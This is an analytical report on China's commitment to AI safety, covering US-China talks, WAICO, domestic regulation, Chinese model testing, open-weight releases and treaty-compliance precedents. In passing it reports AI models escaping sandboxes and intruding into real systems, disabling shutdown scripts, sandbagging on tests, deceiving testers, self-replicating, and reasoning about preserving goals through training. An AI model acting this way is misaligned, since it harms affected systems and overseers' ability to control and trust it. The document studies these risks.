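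China released the Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The plan repeated the call for a shared safety framework, but its practical parts deal with technical exchanges, common standards and helping other countries build AI capacity. It was not binding on any country, including China. Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and Xi repeated the proposal at that autumn's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports.

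The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these proposals with a headquarters. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it, with its headquarters in Shanghai. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to an essay in Asia Times (2026) by Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

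Xi had described WAICO's purpose as cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. At the launch, China also promised developing countries 5,000 training and research places over five years, and new cooperation centres for groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These tasks do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting which models anyone may train. If WAICO improves safety, it will probably do so through standards, since members could adopt the same tests for the models they buy.

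Xi opened the 2026 conference the next day, attending in person for the first time. He called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Safety was one of four themes, alongside openness, cultural exchange and global governance. The speech has no force in international law, but it probably has more influence inside China than any of the signed texts, because officials can cite Xi's words when they ask for money or staff.

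At the United Nations, China has supported processes that include every country. It sponsored a 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI only: a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. Secretary-General Guterres launched the dialogue that September. A commentary published by Fudan University argued that the UN's broad membership counters the impression that a few AI powers are writing the rules for their own benefit. The panel can assess evidence and participants in the dialogue can discuss it, but neither body can issue binding rules.

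Chinese scholars tend to favour a framework centred on the UN. All three scholars back one in the discussion translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. In the introduction, the translator notes deep scepticism that such ideas will lead to effective governance, because the institutions are so divided and countries differ so much in capability.

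### Geneva and the two-year gap

China was at first reluctant to discuss AI risks with the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a senior official for China policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing gave the idea "the cold shoulder" because it resented American export controls and saw the two countries' competition over AI intensifying. He thinks Beijing eventually agreed to talk partly because the world expected the two powers to lead, and partly because it saw little downside. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that China's agreement to talk was weak evidence of genuine buy-in.

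The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. According to Asia Society, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. Neither team could speak with authority for the institutions that test or regulate frontier models. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the talks on AI risks did not resume for two years.

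Explanations for the gap differ. Asia Society mainly blames staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House aides left with the administration and no technical institution kept the channel going. Gewirtz argues that the United States did not want talks, pointing out that JD Vance and other senior Trump officials openly mocked AI safety. Gewirtz served in the previous administration and is not neutral, but Vance's contempt for the subject was public. That contempt does not explain why there was also no second round in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure. For that period, the weakness of the channel or Chinese reluctance is a better guess.

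### From the Beijing summit to the trade talks

The two sides probably resumed talks because of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability that the American company Anthropic released to a limited group in spring 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. She says they then began to worry that American companies would have powerful cyber tools while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed to them. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

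Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk as the summit opened that Washington seemed to be the side pushing to discuss AI. He had "very low expectations" of a hotline or a grand bargain and recommended technical talks on how to test models. His Carnegie colleague Singer (2026) was more hopeful, arguing in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that earlier dialogues had failed but this one could turn out differently.

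Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began in September, about four months after the agreement, during the eighth round of trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry announced the talks, and its spokesman mentioned AI in one sentence after listing tariff arrangements and trade councils.

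The mismatch at Geneva was gone, but only because both governments were now using their trade negotiators. The Treasury has little experience with AI and few staff working on it, and China's Commerce Ministry doesn't test or register models. One advantage of the arrangement is that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, have direct access to the two presidents. But it also ties a safety channel to tariff negotiations, so a trade dispute could interrupt it.

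### What the two governments say they agreed

Days later Xi visited Washington, and both governments confirmed that they would create a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The published accounts of this meeting, and of the meetings before and after it, have less in common than the word "agreed" suggests.

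| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive exchange" on AI and an intergovernmental dialogue, with no agenda given | No formal statement at first. Bessent spoke of "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November |
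| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Trump said the two of them agreed to "do some joint guardrails" |

The difference in names in the September row may matter. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text kept "AI". The American term may be only a new label, but read literally, it would restrict the dialogue to systems beyond human ability and exclude most AI accidents so far.

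The agendas differ too. Bessent expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China may have accepted both items privately, or Bessent may have been describing what he hoped to raise.

The Chinese and American accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differed even more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides "agreed" on only one thing, an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Its only sentence on AI gives Xi's opinion of what the countries should do. Trump presented guardrails as a joint decision the next day, and Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese text would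 give American officials little support if they later accused China of breaking an agreement on AI made in Shenzhen.

### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has published an answer. As of mid-November, they also had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent's only firm statement was that either side should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models.

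This leaves much open, including whether Washington should have told Beijing about an incident in June 2026. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The model was American and the victim Australian, so nothing Chinese was at risk, but the same model might have gone into a Chinese system the next day. Chinese security officials would then have had to decide whether this was an accident or American espionage. Christopher LaRoche fears that confusion because the two governments share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond, according to EconoTimes' summary of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

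Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre, also warned in an essay on the eve of the Beijing summit that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposed talks on terminology, exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants incident reporting, but only if both sides report. China, she wrote, would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance systems defined by the United States alone. Concordia AI, which collected these essays, notes that they are not official policy. Still, they suggest that a Chinese delegation could find people at home ready to write the missing definitions.

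The next session was due in November, but by the 17th the governments had not announced a date. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, and it is unclear whether officials held a separate session that month. The tone of relations was warm, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

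### A warning in the Party's own journal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with much stronger language than any of these diplomatic texts. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such dangers alone.

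According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it, that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and that the essay doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

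The rest of the essay supports the cautious reading. The lines on survival come at the end of a paragraph, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing spends far longer on the gap between rich and poor countries, and on unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing proposes starting with "low-sensitivity" areas such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust for harder subjects later. Work in these areas would do little about a model that has escaped its operators. Still, Qing comes close to that practical problem when complaining that countries have no common rules for reporting flaws in AI models, and that the resulting delay let a single flaw hurt companies in dozens of countries.

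Two months earlier, Chinese officials had sounded much less receptive. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering" after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. She thinks Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. That same weekend, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Rao (2026) reports both the warning and the refusal in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

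A government can, without contradiction, believe that AI might escape human control and reject a slowdown proposed by rivals who are ahead, since a freeze would preserve their lead. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that the Americans were describing.

Chinese official media have also published the case for slowing AI development. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, the AI scientist Zeng Yi said it was better to go a little slower and build a solid foundation for safety than to lead humanity into disaster. He also wanted an international institution with the power to act. Zeng was speaking for himself, but an editor at the paper evidently considered his argument acceptable to publish.

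### Willingness to cooperate, or a bid for influence?

MIRI reads the statements as a sign that China has consistently wanted to coordinate. Besides Xi's speech, its memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". It also quotes Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador in 2023, who wanted humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The memo is a useful collection, but MIRI wants an international agreement and chose quotations that favour one. Five of its twelve entries are mainly about scientists, scholars or their safety network, none of whom can commit the government. The memo dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover the September dismissals.

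On the other reading, Beijing wants status and influence over the rules. Qazi describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western dominance and "a fairly conventional exercise in great-power technology diplomacy", though he doesn't think that makes it insincere. He thinks its appeal to poorer countries is well founded, because few of them have the chips or the money to influence AI on their own. He suggests judging WAICO by whether the promised training and centres appear. That would be a fair test of China's offer to the Global South, but it would provide almost no evidence about China's willingness to guard against loss of control of AI, since Beijing could deliver all 5,000 training places without restraining any laboratory.

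The documents fit better with the view that China is seeking influence, because they offer a great deal of training and development and very little restraint. That view explains less well why the warnings about losing control of AI also appear at home. A government that gave them only to impress foreigners would do so at the UN and in English, but *Qiushi* publishes in Chinese for Party officials, and Chen runs an intelligence service. When such people raise the danger at home, they show other officials that it is acceptable to treat it as a serious subject. This is a small step towards the first condition for genuine buy-in, acceptance by the top leadership.

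A third possibility is that Beijing has not made up its mind. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in September 2025 he had asked people involved in drafting China's AI safety framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They answered, in effect, that the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. That would explain why the warnings become stronger each year while the proposed remedies stay mild.

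Xi would be expected to keep calling for human control under all three readings, so more statements will not show which is correct. The texts show more clearly what China will refuse. China has turned down a slowdown on American terms, and in official essays it has rejected a single regulatory model for every country. Neither objection applies to a proposal for mutual incident reports in which both governments write the definitions.

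## What have Chinese regulators and AI companies done at home?

Chinese AI companies have made safety promises, and the state has added frameworks, rules and export controls. Chinese laboratories now test models for dangerous abilities, and at least two developers have changed how they release models. These domestic steps are the first hard evidence of buy-in, because Chinese regulators and companies have to bear the consequences.

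### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model would become too dangerous without better safeguards, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

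Seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the domestic pledge of December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an MIIT-guided consortium, organised it. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the pledge with the Seoul text and found so much similar or identical wording that he thought Seoul had directly inspired it. Under both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal safety teams.

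The Chinese pledge has more on data security than the Seoul text and adds a clause on open-source models, but it lacks the red lines at the centre of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that Beijing did not want to look restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The omission makes the pledge much easier to keep. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge has promised to look for dangers, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, but has set no point at which it must stop. A Seoul signatory should already have said in public what it would do if tests found such a danger.

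Even so, the pledge could later influence regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance drew up industry recommendations that became the basis of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent when CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025. DeepSeek had not withdrawn its earlier signature, so its absence is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that the company changed its mind. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

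Few of these promises are specific enough to check, but the Seoul promise to publish a framework is. In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, none of them Chinese. The Seoul list had grown to 20 companies, so 12 of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had published a policy and none of the three Chinese ones had. This is a low bar, because a company can publish a policy and ignore it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 may have widened the gap, because it requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, which makes the promise a legal duty for leading American companies.

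Since then, Chinese companies have drawn attention for other kinds of steps. ByteDance has a new safety department, AI Safety in China reported in October 2026, and Z.ai and Moonshot have been more careful about releasing particular models. These steps may do more good than a published policy, but outsiders can't tell from them at what point a company would stop.

### From a future scenario to a present fault

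TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first version said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles, The Straits Times reports.

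TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further by also treating loss of control as something that has begun to happen. It lists models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions among ordinary technical faults such as prompt attacks and weak explainability. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately did worse once they detected a test. It also mentions a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked real systems, much as an OpenAI model did in the summer of 2026. The preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads.

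Two months after Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, TC260 repeated the speech's four safeguards, in the same order, under its principle on loss of control. This is modest evidence that the leadership's concern reaches the people who write standards.

Elsewhere in the document, TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". Its list of safety risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. American chip restrictions therefore count as an AI safety problem under this framework, and an American proposal to "reduce the risks in Framework 3.0" could be read as an offer to ease them.

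Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies followed with narrower guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour and naming "operational loss of control" as a risk.

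TC260 published guidelines on AI emergencies in September 2025. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies to notify regulators of significant ones. The incidents they describe are harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Concordia AI found no mention of loss of control, so a company reporting that its model had escaped would have no category to report it under.

The CAC has issued warnings about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, which *AI Safety in China* covered in September 2026. The warnings impose no new requirements on companies.

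### Which rules bind

The measures differ greatly in legal force.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Responsible body | Could it lead to a penalty for a frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public generative AI services (2023) | Yes | CAC | In principle, but the review centres on data and content |
| AI ethics review (April 2026) | Yes, including for research | MIIT and nine other bodies | Perhaps, depending on standards still to come |
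| AI companion rules (July 2026) | Yes | CAC and four other agencies | No, they cover emotional harm and children |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (revised October 2025) | It adds no duties | None for this purpose | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | None | No |
| General AI law | Not yet passed | Undecided | Not yet |
| Export controls on AI technology (October 2026) | Registration does; the rest began as a draft | Commerce Ministry | Yes, for some exports of hacking technology |

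The registration rule has the longest track record. To register, a company must submit a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, covering subjects such as the origin of its training data and the safety of its content. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the process, according to Lawfare. Chinese regulators can therefore make hundreds of companies document their models before launch, though they have used this power mainly to control content and data.

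Regulators' punishments fit the same pattern. In a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that undress people in photographs or clone voices without consent. There is no well-known case of a Chinese regulator punishing a company because its model evaded control or could help someone build a weapon.

The ethics rules could come closer to addressing frontier risks. They require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they start, with a second round of expert review for some high-risk work. Unlike registration, this review happens while a model is still in the laboratory. But each institution's own committee reviews its projects, unless it hires an outside centre. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports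 that the standards for assessing risks had not yet been issued when the rules came out.

The rules on AI companions show how regulators act when they consider a harm urgent. Regulators banned virtual partners for minors. For other users, they dropped a draft requirement that a person take over the conversation in an emergency such as a suicide threat, and replaced it with a weaker duty to intervene and contact someone. The change made the rule easier for companies to follow at scale. Companies would resist a rule to stop dangerous training runs much more strongly.

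The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI points out that the clause creates no new obligations for developers.

The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and three groups of legal scholars have since published drafts or proposals. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of these groups, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system that threatens human survival. He calls this a "safety valve" and would allow its use only under strict conditions. Beijing can already stop a company, as it did with Ant Group, but with a statute, companies would know in advance what could trigger a halt.

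Opinion in China remains divided on AI legislation. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that the "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. By August a Foreign Ministry official was telling a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into legislation. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) that on 3 November the national planning agency promised to speed up the legislation itself and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The promise doesn't yet give any regulator new powers.

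### Export controls with an exception for open release

China's newest and most concrete measure concerns technology exports. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment. But one rule took effect at once, requiring companies to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

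The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Ministry's spokesman said such tools could be used against critical infrastructure, and that one aim was to keep AI under human control. The Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) described the proposal as a way to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. Both motives are probably real. In July, Chinese authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

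Whether a developer needs an export licence depends on how it supplies its technology. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use a Chinese model that contains restricted technology. If the bank sends its questions to the developer's servers over the internet, the developer has exported nothing. If the developer installs a copy on the bank's own servers, that is an export and needs a licence. Xinhua reports, however, that a company releasing its technology as open source would get a licence almost automatically, and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A developer could therefore face more scrutiny for supplying a copy to one bank than for releasing the model as open source.

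Within a week of the new requirement, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This shows that the ministry can get leading developers to register promptly, but not that it would turn a developer down.

The controls could reduce some misuse by keeping the most dangerous hacking tools from spreading. They do not address the risk of a model resisting shutdown in a Chinese data centre, because they apply only to models that cross a border.

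### What Chinese tests have found

Testing has advanced faster than regulation. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets the thresholds that the companies' pledge lacks. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by how dangerous they are. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and a developer should suspend work on one that crosses a red line.

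The laboratory then applied the method to Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It found no model in the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for their power to persuade people, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. The testers used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so specialists elsewhere can more easily understand and repeat the work. AI models have become far more capable since then, so the absence of red results is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

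Another study from the laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without instructions when demand surged or when they were about to lose some of their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. An operator would have trouble containing the copies, but the result is not evidence of a drive to survive, because the scenarios gave the agents a practical reason to replicate.

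CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, concentrated on hacking risks. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Users with no expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real damage without changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7 percent of the time.

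These are unflattering results for a state-backed institute to publish about leading Chinese companies. But CAICT usually doesn't name the models it tests, so the developers of the two high-risk models avoid embarrassment and their users get no warning.

In the same report, CAICT ranked governing loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. It judged the possible harm to be very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking is good evidence that loss of control was not a pressing concern for one of China's main testing bodies in late 2025, but weaker evidence of its view in late 2026. Three months after the report, CAICT added loss of control to its own benchmark. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the problem was no longer confined to American models. Because CAICT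 ranks risks by their likelihood, it ought to have given this one a higher priority by then.

Concordia AI tracks the trend with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which produces risk indices based on what a model could do in the wrong hands or out of control and how well its safeguards work. A risk can therefore grow even while safeguards improve, if dangerous abilities grow faster. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from the new version, but the May finding is worrying on its own. Most of the detail in Chinese rules and company pledges concerns preventing misuse, the area where safeguards have improved.

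### What Z.ai and Moonshot held back

A developer can act on such findings by delaying a release, restricting it or changing the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, AI Safety in China reported on 10 September 2026. Staged release lets a developer watch how a model behaves with a limited group of users before making it available to everyone. It delayed full access to GLM-5.3, but by 22 October anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

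In October 2026, Apollo Research, a British safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Because the weights are public, people outside Z.ai can study this behaviour more closely, but Z.ai cannot withdraw the model if they find something worse.

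Moonshot made the larger sacrifice. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

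Removing the material is a sensible method for a model with open weights. If a company trains such a model to refuse harmful requests, somebody will probably train the refusals away. Restoring knowledge that the model never had is harder, although a determined attacker can supply the missing material. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, less than two weeks after the launch, so anyone could then download the model with its reduced ability.

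### Why Beijing still allows open weights

Open release is the strongest evidence against the view that China has put frontier safety first. TC260 notes in Framework 3.0 that users of open models can remove or weaken the safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy once someone finds a flaw. Yet Beijing let companies release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 openly. Chinese rules focus on AI service providers and exempt research and open-sourcing. Scholars and company researchers, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, described this exemption in the journal *Science* in 2025. They also recommended more caution with frontier models, because someone could misuse an open one to cause extreme harm.

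China has strong reasons to keep the exemption. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* describes how open models win goodwill abroad, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also undercut expensive American rivals. Open release also helps companies that are short of chips, because people can run the models on their own machines instead of the company's. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release helps China's chip industry and spreads Chinese technical standards in poorer countries.

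There is also a safety argument for openness. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Defenders can inspect an open model and adapt it to their own systems, but attackers can do the same. Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends on what the model can do, and Kimi K3.1 Pro can do much more than its predecessor.

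Beijing may eventually treat models differently according to their risk. Jamestown reported signs of such "tiered governance" in August 2026. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, law scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models, with stricter treatment for those that would pose a serious threat if used maliciously. The October export controls would have been an obvious place to introduce tiers, but the ministry made open release easier than a private transfer.

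### Domestic reasons and foreign examples

Chinese regulators have acted mostly for domestic reasons. The registration rules date from the summer of 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and grew out of older controls on online content. The companion rules protect Chinese children. The export controls keep powerful technology from attackers and rivals. Beijing had reason to adopt each of these measures regardless of other countries' concerns about AI safety.

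Foreign influence is clearest where governments had no obligations. China did not join the government statement on severe AI risks in Seoul, but seven months later its industry alliance copied much of what companies had promised there. The Shanghai AI Laboratory adopted British testing software because it was useful. The international text that helped start the TC260 framework was Xi's own Global AI Governance Initiative. The committee presented the framework in 2024 as a way to carry out that initiative, so China was following its own policy.

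Moonshot's decision is harder to explain. The company said it wanted to limit misuse. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro one week after the Commerce Ministry proposed controls on AI hacking technology, and the ministry had consulted major companies beforehand. Moonshot may have expected trouble if it tried to release a model with stronger hacking abilities to the whole world, or it may have thought the release would be dangerous. Neither explanation involves an international commitment.

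China's domestic motives for restricting AI would survive the collapse of an agreement with Washington. China will keep restricting AI that can attack its power grid whatever an American president does. But these motives do much less to protect people elsewhere when a release benefits China and much of the danger falls on others. Open weights are the clearest example, and no international commitment has yet changed China's policy on them.

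## How has China behaved under earlier international agreements?

No AI commitment has yet required China to give up something it badly wanted, so evidence on whether it keeps such commitments has to come from other fields. Five cases are useful because they differ in who had to comply and how much they had to give up. They are a ban on an ozone-destroying gas, a pledge against commercial hacking, a group of nuclear and missile agreements, membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a ruling on the South China Sea that China rejected.

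### Why a compliance record can mislead

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers whose work in the 1990s shaped the study of treaty compliance, argued that most states keep most of their agreements most of the time. In their view, states usually fall short because the wording is vague, their administration is weak or change takes time, and seldom because they decide to cheat. They therefore expected help and discussion to do more good than punishment.

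George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that this good record proves little, because governments mostly sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what a country would otherwise have done. A country can gain more by cheating on deep agreements, so these need real penalties.

Suppose a government signs ten agreements, eight of which only describe what it already does. If it keeps those eight and one of the other two, its compliance rate is 90 percent, but it has kept only half of the agreements that required it to change its behavior.

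In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein asked whether treaties constrain the countries that join them or merely attract countries that already intended to comply. She studied countries' promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments less, but much of the difference disappeared once she accounted for how they already differed from countries that hadn't.

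Judging China's record therefore means comparing it with what China would have done without each agreement. Nobody can observe that, but China's behaviour before the agreement and how much it had to give up to comply both give clues.

### A banned gas over Korea and Japan

Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, all countries had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers used the gas mainly to make insulating foam. An international fund paid China to close its CFC factories, and China announced that it had done so in 2007, ahead of the deadline.

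Scientists detected the breach by measuring CFC-11 in the atmosphere outside China. The gas breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere, so once production stops, its concentration should keep falling as old foam and cooling equipment leak less of it. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, to a quarter above the average of the previous decade, while countries were reporting almost no production. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that rise.

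Two other measurements suggested where the gas was coming from. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50 percent, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more of the gas. And at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Leaks from old buildings were an unlikely explanation, because their leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

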